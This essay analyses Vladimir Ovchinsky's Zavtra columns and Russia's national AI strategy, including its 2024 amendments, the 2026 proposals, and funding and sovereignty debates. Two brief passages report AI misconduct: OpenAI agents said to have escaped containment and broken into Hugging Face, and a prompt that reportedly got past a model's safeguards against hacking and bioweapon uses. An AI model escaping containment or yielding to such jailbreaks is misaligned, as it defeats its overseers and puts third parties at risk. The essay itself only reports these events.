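# Vladimir Ovchinsky on Russia's AI strategy and state technology policy

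## Who Ovchinsky is and what Russia's AI strategy says

Vladimir Semyonovich Ovchinsky (born 1955) is a Russian criminologist and retired major general of the Interior Ministry, which runs Russia's police. He writes about artificial intelligence for Zavtra ("Tomorrow"), a nationalist newspaper. Russia has had an official AI policy since October 2019, when President Vladimir Putin approved the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence to 2030 (the National AI Strategy). Ovchinsky argues that Russia is behind the United States and China in AI and should catch up through technological sovereignty under state leadership. Technological sovereignty here means a state's ability to build and run the technologies it depends on without foreign suppliers being able to cut it off.

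### Career and affiliations

Ovchinsky spent most of his career in or around the police. He graduated from the Interior Ministry's academy in Omsk in 1976, served ten years in the Moscow region's police and then worked for six at the ministry's research institute. He was an assistant to the interior minister from 1995 to 1997 and headed the Russian bureau of Interpol from 1997 to 1999. He then spent two years as a journalist at the newspaper Moskovskiye Novosti and a year as vice-president of the SUAL Group, an aluminium company. From 2004 to 2011 he advised the chairman of the Constitutional Court. His author profile on the Russian news site Особая буква, *Владимир Овчинский*, lists him as a criminologist and vice-president of the Union of Criminalists and Criminologists. In March 2012 he commented for the site on the police siege of a gunman in Toulouse, the kind of subject Russian media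 usually asked him about.

None of these posts was in computing. Ovchinsky came to AI through crime and law, and the books on AI he has written with Elena Larina are about those subjects. He has called himself a student of Pobisk Kuznetsov, a Soviet systems theorist.

He belongs to the Izborsky Club, a conservative policy group that the novelist Alexander Prokhanov founded in 2012. An undated SourceWatch profile, *Alexander Andreyevich Prokhanov*, lists Prokhanov as both the club's founder and the editor-in-chief of Zavtra, and describes the newspaper as extreme-right, with a mix of ultranationalist and communist views. Laruelle (2016), in *The Izborsky Club, or the New Conservative Avant‐Garde in Russia*, argued that the club was the first body to unite a large group of self-identified nationalists and anti-liberals with the aim of influencing the authorities. In Laruelle's account, Russian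 think tanks offer a range of ideological "products" that officials can sample, make official or reject. Membership therefore places Ovchinsky among people who want to shape policy, but it is not evidence that anyone in government has taken up his ideas.

### How to read the Zavtra columns

Several of Ovchinsky's columns from September and October 2026 are press digests, which mainly translate or summarise another publication's article with little or no comment of his own. Zavtra runs some of them under the heading "Переводы" ("Translations"), but the heading is easy to miss because his name and picture appear at the top, as they do on his essays.

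Ovchinsky's column *ИИ и сознание* (2026) ("AI and Consciousness"), dated 4 October, opens with the unattributed claim that people often assume consciousness arose from higher intelligence, and so fear that an AI will one day wake up and take charge. It then introduces Jeff Stibel, a researcher who thinks the assumption is wrong, and credits a Popular Mechanics article of 1 October in one line. The column goes on to follow the article's account of Stibel's theory, in which cognition is the modelling of the world and consciousness is the management of conflicts inside a system whose own survival is at stake. One italicised sentence says that models such as Gemini and ChatGPT can pursue only the goals that people set for them. The italics make this look like a point Ovchinsky is emphasising himself, but it is part of the summary of Stibel.

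A critique follows the summary, under the heading "Commentary by the Chinese AI DeepSeek". According to the critique, Stibel's main idea is reasonable, the thermostat example is a stretch, and the claim that settling internal conflicts simply *is* feeling is "a beautiful phrase, but not an argument". Someone skimming could easily mistake this for Ovchinsky's verdict, but he doesn't give his own view in either the summary or the critique.

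The column of 9 September, *ИИ стал умнее людей?* (2026) ("Has AI Become Smarter than People?"), combines two American newspaper reports of 3 September. Ovchinsky credits the Washington Post with the news that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, considered the company's Astra model to meet its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He credits the New York Times with an account of OpenAI agents that escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a hub for open-source AI. Between the two reports is a question in bold type, credited to neither paper, about how OpenAI will keep control of its AGI. The question and the title may well be Ovchinsky's own, but neither amounts to a position on Russian policy.

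A practical way to attribute a passage is to find the line that names the foreign publication, treat the surrounding text as that publication's until a new label appears, and then check whose label that is. Missing quotation marks don't show whose words they are, because a translator's paraphrase and a columnist's opinion look the same on the page.

An author's choice of articles shows what he pays attention to, and a long run of similar choices shows a lasting interest. Both of these columns concern the fear that people will lose control of AI. But choosing an article doesn't show that he agrees with it. A columnist might translate a report about an American laboratory losing control of its agents because he fears AI, because he wants Russia to have equally capable agents, or because the story embarrasses the Americans, and the translation would be the same in each case.

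Life.ru's *«Американцам и китайцам не снилось»* (2026) ("Americans and Chinese Never Dreamed of It"), a news item of 6 September, is better evidence of what Ovchinsky thinks. Life.ru attributed to him by name the claim that the Soviet Union did serious work on AI, at a higher level than its foreign equivalents. The item still calls for some caution, because a journalist wrote the summary and Life.ru receives funding from Russia's digital ministry, which has an interest in flattering stories about domestic technology. It shows that Ovchinsky thinks highly of Soviet AI, but not whether Soviet laboratories deserved that opinion.

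### The 2019 strategy

Putin signed Decree No. 490, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation*, on 10 October 2019. The decree is short, and the substance is in the attached National AI Strategy, which Putin approved in the decree. He also ordered the government to draw up a federal AI project, report to him on progress every year, and set aside money in each budget from 2020 to 2030.

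Russia's AI strategy defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can simulate human cognitive functions, including learning and finding solutions without a predetermined algorithm, and can achieve results on specific tasks "at least comparable" to those of human intellectual activity. The set includes communications infrastructure and data-handling services as well as software, which helps explain why so much of the strategy concerns data centres and processors. The strategy separately lists artificial general intelligence, a system that can solve varied problems and adapt to new conditions as a person does, as a goal for basic research.

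The strategy was optimistic about Russia's position. It cited strong schooling in mathematics and physics, regular first places in international Olympiads, and a rank among the top ten countries for publications in physics, mathematics and chemistry. It also warned that the few leading players in the global market were putting up barriers to everyone else, and that Russia would come to lag economically and technologically if it failed to develop enough competitive AI. It did not say that Russia was already behind, though its stated aim of entering the group of world leaders implies that Russia was not yet among them.

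The strategy's overall goals were a better quality of life, national security, and a competitive economy with leading positions in AI worldwide. It set targets with deadlines in six areas under these goals.

| Area | By 2024 | By 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | A significant increase in articles, citations, registered results and solutions in practical use | No separate target |
| Software | Open-source libraries, coordinated by Russian researchers, in wide use around the world | Russian developers among the leaders of the global market |
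| Data | Labelled datasets on public platforms, open to Russian organisations | Enough published data for all urgent AI tasks |
| Computing | High-performance data centres; Russian microprocessors equal to foreign ones in speed and energy efficiency | Wide use of those processors in Russia and abroad; specialised data centres that run on them |
| Staff | Significantly more people with AI skills; high salaries and good working conditions | World-class degree programmes and no shortage of specialists |
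| Regulation | The legal conditions that the strategy needs | A flexible system that protects public safety and stimulates development |

For research, the strategy promised long-term priority funding, incentives for private investors, and better access to computing and datasets for scientists. Its list of basic research topics runs from self-learning systems to algorithms modelled on bee swarms and ant hills. The strategy also called for common methods of collecting and labelling data, storage primarily inside Russia, and priority access for Russian public bodies and organisations. The datasets were to include medical, industrial and weather data, and video surveillance footage.

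The computing measures included state support for designing and producing domestic processors, the purchase of any intellectual property rights this required, shared prototyping centres, and preferential access to data centres for developers and researchers. The staffing measures included AI modules at every level of education and more student competitions. They also included competitive pay to attract foreign specialists and Russians living abroad, and easier access to work permits and citizenship for foreigners.

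The strategy took a permissive approach to regulation, on the grounds that excessive rules might significantly slow development. It proposed creating experimental legal regimes for access to data, simplifying procedures for testing new systems, and delegating some official decisions to AI, except those that might infringe people's rights. It also called for ethical rules on how people and AI interact.

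Very few of these targets can be assessed from the strategy alone. It gives no number for "significant increase" and leaves the figures to an action plan that the government still had to write. The main exception is the processor target, which had a 2024 deadline and can be checked by comparing the speed and energy use of Russian and foreign chips.

Technological sovereignty is one of the strategy's seven basic principles. The English translation explains it as the "necessary level" of Russian "self-sufficiency" in AI, achieved in part through the predominant use of domestic technology. The Russian text, *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2019), uses *самостоятельность*, which is closer to "independence". That weaker term fits the rest of the strategy better, because a country that planned to make everything itself would have little use for most of the strategy's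 other goals, which include foreign recruits, joint research with other countries and a large share of the world market.

The principle sets no threshold for the "necessary level", and predominant use of domestic technology does not guarantee safety against being cut off from foreign supplies. A Russian company that runs a Russian-built model on imported processors could arguably satisfy the principle as worded, but it could not expand if the processors stopped arriving.

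The strategy also describes state-led development, in which government sets the direction and supplies much of the money. Funding was to come from public budgets, state funds, state corporations and companies with state participation, along with private investment. A government commission would coordinate the work, and an association would represent AI businesses and scientific organisations. The strategy does leave room for a market, as another of its seven principles rules out restrictions on competition between Russian AI organisations.

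### The 2024 amendments

The drafters had planned to amend the strategy every three years, but the amendments came in February 2024, more than four years after the original and two years into the full-scale war in Ukraine. TASS reported on 16 February that Putin had signed about 40 pages of changes. The strategy's end date was still 2030.

The 2019 strategy identified a handful of dominant market players as the obstacle abroad, but the 2024 amendments pointed to foreign governments. They cited "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries", meaning sanctions, and a decision by such countries to restrict access to AI technologies. The amendments listed the resulting problems as a lack of data-processing capacity, insufficient development of domestic AI solutions, and shortages of skilled staff and innovative research. The 2019 strategy had promised results by 2024 in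 much the same areas. The list does not prove that every target was missed, and sanctions explain part of the trouble, but it is hard to reconcile with success on computing.

The amendments also call for the annual volume of services in AI development and operation to reach at least 60 billion rubles by 2030, up from 12 billion in 2022. The number of university graduates specialising in AI should rise from 3,000 to 15,500 a year, and the share of citizens who trust AI from 55% to 80%.

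The 60 billion ruble target was worth about $656 million at the exchange rate TASS used. In its 2019 strategy, Russia cited a forecast that the world market for AI solutions would reach almost $140 billion by 2024, and hoped for a "significant share" of it. Even if Russia met the target, its 2030 volume would be under half a percent of that 2024 forecast. The comparison is rough because the two figures may not count the same things, but no plausible adjustment would make Russia's share significant.

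### The 2026 proposal

By 24 November 2026, Russia had a draft national plan for introducing AI, according to a headline on the state news site Vesti. Two days later, at the AI Journey conference, Putin proposed updating the National AI Strategy and approving a "national action plan" for AI. He probably meant this draft, though he did not identify the plan in the remarks Vesti published.

Putin argued that leading in AI requires people and autonomous systems to work together smoothly, as well as advanced products, and that Russia must reorganise management, production, the economy and the social sphere to make this cooperation possible. He gave the task to a commission on the development of AI technologies, the television channel Zvezda reported in *Путин предложил обновить Нацстратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года* (2026).

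The end date of the strategy is unclear from these reports. The Vesti report, *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года* (Балакирев, 2026), quoted Putin as proposing to update the strategy "рассчитанную до 2036 года", roughly "designed to run to 2036". In Russian, the phrase can describe either the existing strategy or the updated one, and the headline in Звезда is equally ambiguous. 2036 is probably the new end date, because the strategy ran to 2030 in 2019 and still did after the amendments of February 2024, though Putin could have extended it after that. A proposal in a speech does not yet change the strategy.

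In the same speech, Putin called for developing sovereign AI models and protecting Russian infrastructure from external dependence, according to Герцен (2026), in *Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ и указал на риски "теневого" использования*. A sovereign model is one that a country develops and controls within its borders, but definitions differ on whether it may run on foreign chips or start from a foreign base model. Under the loosest definition, a Chinese open-weight model adapted in Moscow on American processors could count as sovereign.

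## Ovchinsky's case that Russia is behind the United States and China

Ovchinsky appears to think that Russia has fallen behind the United States and China in AI, but this is an inference, because it is hard to find him saying so outright. He has devoted several columns in 2026 to the race between those two countries and barely mentions Russia in them. He has also told an interviewer about a Soviet project that he thinks was ahead of both. He offers no figures for the lag. He has no known comment on the 2019 decree, though he has published a great deal since then and one may exist.

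### The columns on the American and Chinese race

Four columns from June and July 2026, mostly press digests, show what Ovchinsky thinks his readers should worry about.

On 20 June, Ovchinsky (2026) translated a leading article from The Economist in *ИИ наделил Америку огромной новой властью* ("AI Has Given America Enormous New Power"). It reported that the Trump administration had ordered the American company Anthropic to block foreigners from Fable and Mythos, its most advanced models. The government was reacting to a prompt that reportedly got round Fable's safeguards against uses such as hacking and building biological weapons. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. The Economist expected the ban to be brief but thought it might lead to a hierarchy like the one for fighter aircraft, in which America kept the F-22 for itself and let its allies have the F-35. America would hold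 back the best models for cyberattack and war, allies might get the next best, and everyone else could buy something weaker.

Zavtra printed four of the article's points in bold italics. Access to the best AI may depend on a decision in the Oval Office. America must decide how to use this power, and the rest of the world how to respond. America should not want to give other countries a reason to unite with China. Those countries should strengthen their own positions rather than turn to protectionism. The emphasis is probably Ovchinsky's, and it is the closest the column comes to a warning of his own about the economic and military consequences of depending on the United States. The Economist was mainly concerned with America's allies, especially Europe, which it thought might have a fifteenth of America's computing power. Russia is under American sanctions, so it could hardly expect to be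 treated as well as those allies.

*Китай лидирует в технологической гонке с США* (2026) ("China Leads the Technology Race with the US") appeared a week later. Its title goes further than its reporting. According to the Washington Post article that fills the first half, American AI companies are ahead for now, but their lead may not last because Chinese competitors sell cheaper products with wider appeal. An executive at the Chinese company Z.ai told a conference in Singapore that the Americans sell Rolls-Royces and the Chinese sell Mercedes. The second half covers American fears about China's military use of AI, drawing on a report by Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Remler writes that the Chinese are reportedly experimenting with AI that turns streams of intelligence into packages of targets, tracks logistics and assesses battle damage.

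The 21 July column, *Новые модели ИИ в США и Китае* (2026) ("New AI Models in the US and China"), cites the Washington Post on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, where Chinese models handled almost half of American traffic in the last week of June, up from 16% at the start of the year. A million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 on one cloud network, while Anthropic charged $25 for the same amount from Claude Opus 4.8. The column also cites a Reuters report that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to Chinese models. This may be its most important point for a country in Russia's position, since free Chinese models are the obvious substitute for American ones.

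*Китай строит новый глобальный порядок в сфере ИИ* ("China Is Building a New Global Order in AI"), from 19 July 2026, mentions Russia as one of the 29 members of an AI cooperation organisation that China had just founded. The rest of its discussion of the new order concerns Xi Jinping's promotion of open-source AI and his criticism of the American approach.

Ovchinsky's expertise is in the study of crime, which he mentions only in passing in these columns. Their common theme is that two powers set the terms and other countries have to choose between them or find some leverage, though he leaves readers to infer where that puts Russia.

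### The Kuznetsov story

In an interview with Tsargrad, a conservative Orthodox outlet, Ovchinsky came closer to explaining how Russia lost ground. Life.ru summarised the interview in September 2026. In his account, the scientist Pobisk Kuznetsov designed a "system for the mathematical management of society" that could run the military and the economy of a huge country. Ovchinsky said that he already knew the words "artificial intelligence" at the time, and that the Soviet work was at a level neither the Americans nor the Chinese had dreamed of. He said the system needed the approval of the country's leaders, and that the project was blocked in 1988 for fear of a bad reaction in the West.

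Kuznetsov may well have designed something like the system Ovchinsky describes. He is known for his work on planning and managing large projects, and another Soviet scientist, Viktor Glushkov, proposed a national computer network to run the planned economy in the 1960s. Glushkov tried for the rest of his life to get the network fully funded, but never succeeded. Soviet researchers were also strong in theory. *Искусственный интеллект в СССР* ("Artificial Intelligence in the USSR"), published in the Russian science magazine ТехИнсайдер, traces the field from when it was officially a "pseudoscience" to world conferences and the support vector machine, a method of classifying data with roots in Soviet mathematics.

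The claim that the system was superior relies on Ovchinsky's word. Life.ru's summary mentions no working installation, no test against a foreign system and no document. A design on paper might have been better than anything in America, but a system that ran an army and an economy would have needed enormous amounts of data and computing power. By the 1980s the Soviet computer industry was largely building machines modelled on Western ones, and was years behind. Being ahead of China would have been much easier, since China in 1988 was poor and had a small computer industry.

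Ovchinsky also calls himself a student of Kuznetsov, so he is not a detached witness. In 1988 he was probably working at the Interior Ministry's research institute. He could have heard about the project there or from Kuznetsov himself, but neither would mean he was present when the leadership made its decision.

The reason he gives for the cancellation, fear of foreign opinion, is the weakest part of the story. Life.ru's summary does not say who blocked the project or how Ovchinsky knows why. The web address of the Tsargrad article contains a different, more sensational explanation, in which a CIA agent gave Gorbachev an order and Russia "rolled back". An editor may have written that, so it would be unfair to attribute it to Ovchinsky. Soviet economic reform is another possible explanation. A law that took effect in January 1988 gave state enterprises more control over their own plans, and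 a system for managing the whole economy mathematically would have conflicted with that reform whatever the West thought.

Loren Graham, a historian of Russian science at MIT, offered a different explanation from Ovchinsky's for why Soviet and Russian inventions so seldom turn into industries. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment's Politika site, recalls Graham speaking at a 2016 panel in St Petersburg organised by the state-owned bank Sber. Graham told the audience that Russia had a long record of developing new technologies and always failed to commercialise them. "You want the milk without the cow," he said. He blamed Russia's social and economic environment, which would explain many failures over a long period, whereas Ovchinsky's account depends on a particular act of cowardice in 1988.

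Even if every detail of the Kuznetsov story is true, it explains little about the present. Today's leading models are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text, using methods that companies developed long after 1988. By Ovchinsky's own account, China was behind the Soviet Union at the time, and it is now one of the two leaders, so a country could evidently catch up without whatever Russia lost when the project ended.

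### Money and people

Soon after the decree, Nocetti (2020) wrote for the French think tank Ifri that Russia looked like an "outsider" beside the United States and China.

An index that China released in 2024 gives the broadest numerical comparison. According to The Moscow Times (2024), an independent newspaper critical of the Kremlin, the index showed that China had 50 times as many AI professionals as Russia, 10 times as many AI patents and 239 times the funding. The United States was ahead of China, often by a factor of two or more. China has an interest in looking good on its own index, but it would have had less reason to rank the United States first if that were its aim.

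China also has about ten times Russia's population. Per head, the two countries are about level on patents, but China has about five times as many AI professionals and about 24 times as much funding. Patents are the least informative of the three measures because they count registered inventions whether or not anybody uses them. Funding matters most for building large models, and total funding is a better guide than funding per head because training a model costs the same in a small country as in a big one.

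Public budgets show a similar gap. The Russian government allocated 5.2 billion rubles, or about $57 million, to AI research in 2024, The Moscow Times (2023) reported. The American government had allocated fifty times as much in 2022, which comes to roughly $2.9 billion, and venture capital firms had invested seven times that amount, or roughly $20 billion.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to Russia because it sets a government research budget against private investment and leaves out what Sber and the internet company Yandex spend on their own models. Russian salaries are also lower, so a given sum buys more work, but not more chips, because Russia has to import the best ones and sanctions tend to raise their price. The figures are two to four years old, and American spending has grown so much since then that the spending gap has probably widened.

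Kiselev adds some indirect evidence. Research and development spending has barely changed as a share of Russian GDP since 2010, and Russia scores badly on an international index of how well countries compete for talent. In 2020 the Russian stock market was worth 45% of GDP, compared with 80% in China and 195% in the United States. Stock market value is not specific to AI, but it gives an idea of how easily companies can raise private money. The 2020 figures predate the full-scale war in Ukraine and the boom in generative AI, so they are better evidence of an old disadvantage than of the current gap.

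Russia's technical talent still exists, but some of it now works abroad. Arkady Volozh, who founded Yandex, set up Nebius, a computing company based in the Netherlands. In 2025 Nebius signed a multi-billion-dollar agreement to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Kiselev argues that no company based in Russia could have won that deal, partly because of sanctions and partly because no global corporation wants Russian state agencies to have access to its data. Counting capable Russian engineers would therefore overstate how much they build in Russia.

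### Models and chips

Russia has its own language models. The best known is Sber's GigaChat, which Kiselev describes as a niche product for the domestic market, particularly the state sector. He is describing its customers, and a model can be good without selling abroad. But the articles Ovchinsky translated show that Chinese companies have won foreign users on price and openness while still trailing the Americans in capability. A Russian model could in principle have done the same.

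Computing capacity is harder to measure. Russia acknowledged a shortage in the 2024 amendments to its National AI Strategy, and much of what it has added since may have come through unofficial channels. In *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, Sokolov argues that Russian AI is years behind the West and that the Kremlin claims "AI sovereignty" while relying on Western hardware from the grey market. One example is the Delta Sprut XL, a Russian-made computer that runs on smuggled AI chips, although some of the adaptation may happen in Russia. Smuggled chips don't appear in official statistics, so any total for Russia is likely to be a guess.

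The same analysis gives the best reason to think the lag is uneven. Sokolov finds that Russia is fielding AI-capable weapons despite it, and is learning to mass-produce crude automated ones from smuggled parts. A drone that has to recognise a vehicle needs far less computing than a leading language model, so Russia can be years behind in frontier AI and still be dangerous on the battlefield.

### The more favourable Russian assessments

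Russian officials and experts mostly accept that the United States and China lead in AI. They disagree with the foreign critics about how much this matters and how high Russia ranks among the other countries.

Russia's Economic Development Ministry sorted countries into three groups in slides on AI policy. The United States and China are the leaders, which create new technologies and set the direction. Russia is in the second group, with India, the EU countries, South Korea and Japan. These countries have their own AI and are "trying to catch up". The third group is the consumers in South-East Asia, Africa and South America, which have no AI of their own and follow one of the leaders.

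This ranking is hard to reconcile with the Chinese index, in which Russia was behind every original BRICS member except South Africa on professionals, patents and funding. Brazil was therefore ahead of Russia on all three, yet the ministry puts all of South America in the bottom group. The two rankings could both be right because they measure different things. The ministry looks at whether a country has its own AI products, which favours Russia, while the index measures the resources a country has for AI. Having a domestic model is a real achievement, but it is a low threshold for a group that also includes South Korea and Japan.

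Kirill Chernovol, a researcher at Moscow's Gaidar Institute, was slightly less generous about Russia's position in the institute's item *Kirill Chernovol*. He described the generative AI market as a de facto duopoly of the United States and China, and thought Russia had the potential to join the secondary powers, which implies that it was not yet securely among them. He also expected most countries to struggle against the leaders because competing requires huge investment in computing.

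The most upbeat official account came from Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of Putin's administration, at a meeting of the new Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai in July 2026. As Алешин (2026) reported for Vesti, Oreshkin said that Russia was developing its own large language models and cloud platforms and was ready to share practical solutions. He also claimed that Russia had unique expertise in combining nuclear power with high-performance computing. That could be an advantage, because data centres need a lot of electricity, but the electricity is of limited use to AI without chips. Nothing Oreshkin said contradicts Kiselev, since a country can have its own models and still not be a contender.

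Others think Russia should stop trying to match the leaders directly. Alexander Boukhanovsky told ITMO News, the news service of a St Petersburg university, that both the United States and China have more scientists than Russia, because of demographics and other factors. He wanted "asymmetric solutions", such as AI models that replicate scientific creativity, to make up for the shortage. His proposal is weakened by the fact that the leaders can also use AI in science, and have more computing power for it. The AI specialist Igor Ashmanov was blunter in an interview with the news site Nakanune.RU, headlined *Ашманов: Мы не догоним США в сфере ИИ, нужны асимметричные действия* ("Ashmanov: We Won't Catch Up with the US in AI, We Need Asymmetric Actions").

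### Which warnings the figures support

The figures strongly support the claim in Ovchinsky's columns that the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else. Russia's own Economic Development Ministry says the same, which makes the claim difficult to dismiss as foreign propaganda. The figures do not support his headline that China leads the United States. The Chinese index and the article under that headline both put the United States ahead.

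Ovchinsky's warning about dependence is also sound, and the case for it is stronger than the one in the Economist article he translated. The article warned about losing access to American models, which Russia can partly replace with its own or with Chinese ones. If Sokolov is right about the smuggled chips, Russia also depends on the United States and its partners for the hardware needed to run those replacements.

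Russia's lag in frontier AI would matter a great deal militarily if the best models came to decide the outcome of cyberwarfare, as The Economist feared, but so far it has mattered much less for drones.

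## Ovchinsky's case for technological sovereignty and state leadership

Ovchinsky is not known to have made a case for technological sovereignty or state leadership in AI. Readers can only infer that he supports either from his membership of the Izborsky Club, his praise for Kuznetsov's plan to manage society mathematically, and the articles he chooses to translate. He has published a great deal and may have made the case somewhere, but in his known writing he doesn't explain what Russia should build, what the government should pay for or what it should leave to companies.

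Russian officials and academics have argued for such a policy in public. Their version, which is not Ovchinsky's, is specific enough to weigh against the objections.

### The column on Xi Jinping

Ovchinsky's most detailed column on state leadership is about China. *Как Си Цзиньпин планирует завоевать будущее* ("How Xi Jinping Plans to Conquer the Future", 26 September 2026) is a digest of a New York Times report by Vivian Wang. Zavtra ran it under "Translations".

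Wang traces the campaign to a speech Xi gave to China's leading scientists and engineers in June 2014. Xi had read a paper predicting that robots with AI would transform the world economy and that China would be their largest market. He told the audience that China should be the leading producer as well as the biggest buyer. Pan Yunhe, a respected AI researcher, then organised a group to draft a long-term strategy. Pan argued that China's huge population would provide data for training models and demand for the products. China published its first national AI plan in 2017, aiming to lead the world by 2030. Some of the plan's passages were almost identical to Pan's paper.

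In the report, economists estimate that state funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more in 2025. In a technology park that Xi visited in February 2026, the city government gives companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars. Beijing also wants AI tools and agents to reach 90% of Chinese society by 2030, though it hasn't explained how it will measure this.

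Chinese officials rarely mention artificial general intelligence. They are more interested in robots to replace retiring workers, digital copies of the best city doctors for poor villages, and better surveillance. They are also wary of calls to slow AI development. American export controls have left China short of the computing power needed to train the best models, so officials think a slowdown now would preserve America's lead.

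All of this is Wang's reporting. Zavtra italicized a few passages, including Xi's remark that China's strength is its ability to choose the right direction and stick to it, and a sentence about his support for open-source models. It also italicized a list of controls: strict rules on what chatbots may say, court warnings against blindly replacing workers, and a ban on foreign travel for some leading AI entrepreneurs. If Ovchinsky chose the italics, he was interested in how the Chinese state restrains AI companies as well as how it helps them, but the italics don't show whether he approved of the travel ban.

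### The column on Silicon Valley

A month later, on 28 October, Ovchinsky published *ИИ с думой о будущем* (2026) ("AI with the Future in Mind"). It appeared on his Zavtra blog instead of under "Translations", but it is also a press digest, of a New York Times essay by Linda Kinstler.

Kinstler argues that the big technology companies are now competing more for the right to predict the future than for customers, staff or computing power. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg published a manifesto promising people more freedom if Meta's principles guided AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council in September that AI could let more people take part in the future or cause them to lose control of it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a voluntary slowdown to delay the future by a year or two. Their predictions differ, but Kinstler thinks each man claims special knowledge of what is coming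 and treats the spread of AI as inevitable.

She sees this as a danger to democracy. She cites the British philosopher Jonathan White, who calls an open future a "democratic resource" because people have to imagine unlikely alternatives before they can fight for them. Abolitionists, for example, needed to believe in a future without slavery.

The column's subtitle is "можно ли его отдать Кремниевой долине?" ("can it be handed over to Silicon Valley?"), where "it" could mean AI or the future. The question may be Ovchinsky's own, and a Zavtra reader could easily take it as an argument for putting the Russian state in charge instead.

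Kinstler's essay gives little support to that reading. She is just as worried about governments that claim to know the future. She cites the political scientist Dan Edelstein, who writes that belief in a near and perfect future led some people to accept a temporary suspension of democratic principles. She also discusses Cold War planners such as Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, who developed scenarios for thermonuclear war, and the sociologist Daniel Bell, who led a commission on the year 2000. In her account, their efforts to quantify the future left ordinary people with less influence over it. The same criticism would apply to Kuznetsov's system for managing society, which Ovchinsky admires, so he may not agree with the essay he translated.

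### Which dependence is dangerous

Ovchinsky comes closest to taking his own position on dependence in his June digest of The Economist, where warnings about American power appear in bold. But the bold passages also include the advice against protectionism, which makes the column harder to use as an argument for replacing imports.

Alexander Safonov, a professor at the Russian government's Financial University, said that everything needed to run a sovereign model must be inside Russia so that nobody can switch it off. Mulko (2026) interviewed him for Vesti in *Эксперт объяснил важность суверенного искусственного интеллекта* ("Expert Explains the Importance of Sovereign AI"), as the upper house of parliament prepared to consider a bill defining "sovereign" and "national" AI. Safonov did not think the origin of the chips was the main problem. He said developers who start from open-source code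 should prefer code from friendly countries.

This definition is practical because it deals with the quickest way to lose access. A foreign company can turn off an online service in minutes, but it can't delete a model that a Russian company has downloaded and runs on its own computers. The definition is less useful against a gradual loss of access. A data centre full of American chips would keep working after a new embargo, but its owners would struggle to replace broken chips or buy faster ones. A friendly country could also stop releasing its latest models, which Beijing was reportedly considering in July.

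Konstantin Pantserev of St Petersburg State University has a more ambitious goal than Safonov. His *Технологии искусственного интеллекта как основа обеспечения технологического суверенитета* ("AI Technologies as a Basis for Technological Sovereignty") examines how the United States keeps its technological dominance and how the Eurasian Economic Union, a bloc of Russia and four smaller economies, could build AI independently of Western technology. The bloc would still depend on foreign suppliers, most likely Chinese ones, because none of its five members makes advanced AI chips in quantity.

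The researchers Ignatov and Kerimi raise the problem of treating AI as a security matter at all. Once officials consider a technology vital to national security, they have a reason to restrict data, foreign partners and publication, and critics of a wasteful project can look disloyal. This hurts hospitals, factories and universities, most of which need AI that works and have little use for secrecy. According to Ovchinsky's July column on the Shanghai conference, Xi made a similar complaint about the United States, criticising countries that stretch the idea of national security too far in AI or put their own security above that of others.

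Sanctions are a good reply to this objection because they show that the security problem is real. The United States has already cut Russia off from advanced chips, and its June 2026 order against foreign users of Anthropic's models showed that even allies could lose access overnight. But a shop that loses its foreign chatbot can use another one, so the threat justifies protecting only systems whose failure would do serious damage, such as those that run the power grid or the armed forces.

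### What Russia should build itself

Ovchinsky is not known to have listed the technologies that Russia should make at home. In November 2026, Putin said they should include foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. RT (2026), a Russian state outlet, reported that he said Russia must itself control the models' safety, quality and behaviour.

Katukov and Smorodinskaya (2025), two economists at the Russian Academy of Sciences, question whether Russia has the means to achieve such ambitions. *Технологический суверенитет и технологическое лидерство России* ("Russia's Technological Sovereignty and Technological Leadership") assesses the government's goals for 2030 against the limits of the domestic economy. This focus on domestic limits is useful because Russian officials tend to blame foreign governments for technological problems, and lifting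 sanctions would not remove those limits.

Market size is one such limit. A company that sells mainly in Russia has to recover the fixed cost of training a large model from far fewer customers than an American or Chinese rival. The same is true of designing a processor, and even more so of building a factory to make it. The government could cover the difference, but that would leave less money for everything else, and it would have to keep paying because models and chips soon go out of date.

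Supporters of sovereignty can answer that the extra cost is a kind of insurance. Suppose domestic models cost a company 100 million rubles a year more than foreign ones, and losing access to the foreign ones would cost it 500 million. The domestic models are worth the money if the chance of losing access in any year is above one in five. Few Russian companies would have thought the risk that high in 2019, but many might after the sanctions of 2022.

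The insurance works only if the domestic product is still available when foreign supplies stop, and computing power is the weak point. Govorit Moskva (2026) reported in *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ* ("German Gref Says Russian Neural Networks Lag Behind Chinese AI Models") that Gref, the head of Sber, called limited computing capacity the main reason for Russia's slow progress. He said the winners in AI are those who can run many experiments in parallel, which takes a lot of computing power. He put Russia about six months behind Chinese models "by all estimates" and feared the lag would last.

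A six-month gap would be impressively small, given how much more money China has. But Gref runs the bank that makes GigaChat, and he didn't identify the estimates he cited. Chinese companies also publish many of their models and methods, which makes it easier for others to follow close behind than to overtake them. Speakers at a Russian information security conference in September were more pessimistic. BFM.ru (2026) reported that they expected a lack of computing power to widen the gap with the United States and China, a view its headline attributed to Yandex's director of AI development. Sber and Yandex have a reason to stress the shortage, because both would benefit if the government bought or subsidised more computing, but they also know better than anyone how much computing they have.

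Maxim Oreshkin, the deputy head of Putin's administration, replied to Gref at the same event that making models bigger eventually runs into limits, and that how people use a model and fit it into real work matters much more. Chinese officials, with their 90% target, seem to think similarly. The argument is sensible for a country short of chips, but it weakens the case for building everything at home. If good use matters more than the model, a Russian hospital could get most of the benefit from a Chinese open-source model on its own computers. Putin's demand for control over a model's behaviour is harder to meet with a Chinese model, because its original developers chose the training data.

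### What the state should direct and pay for

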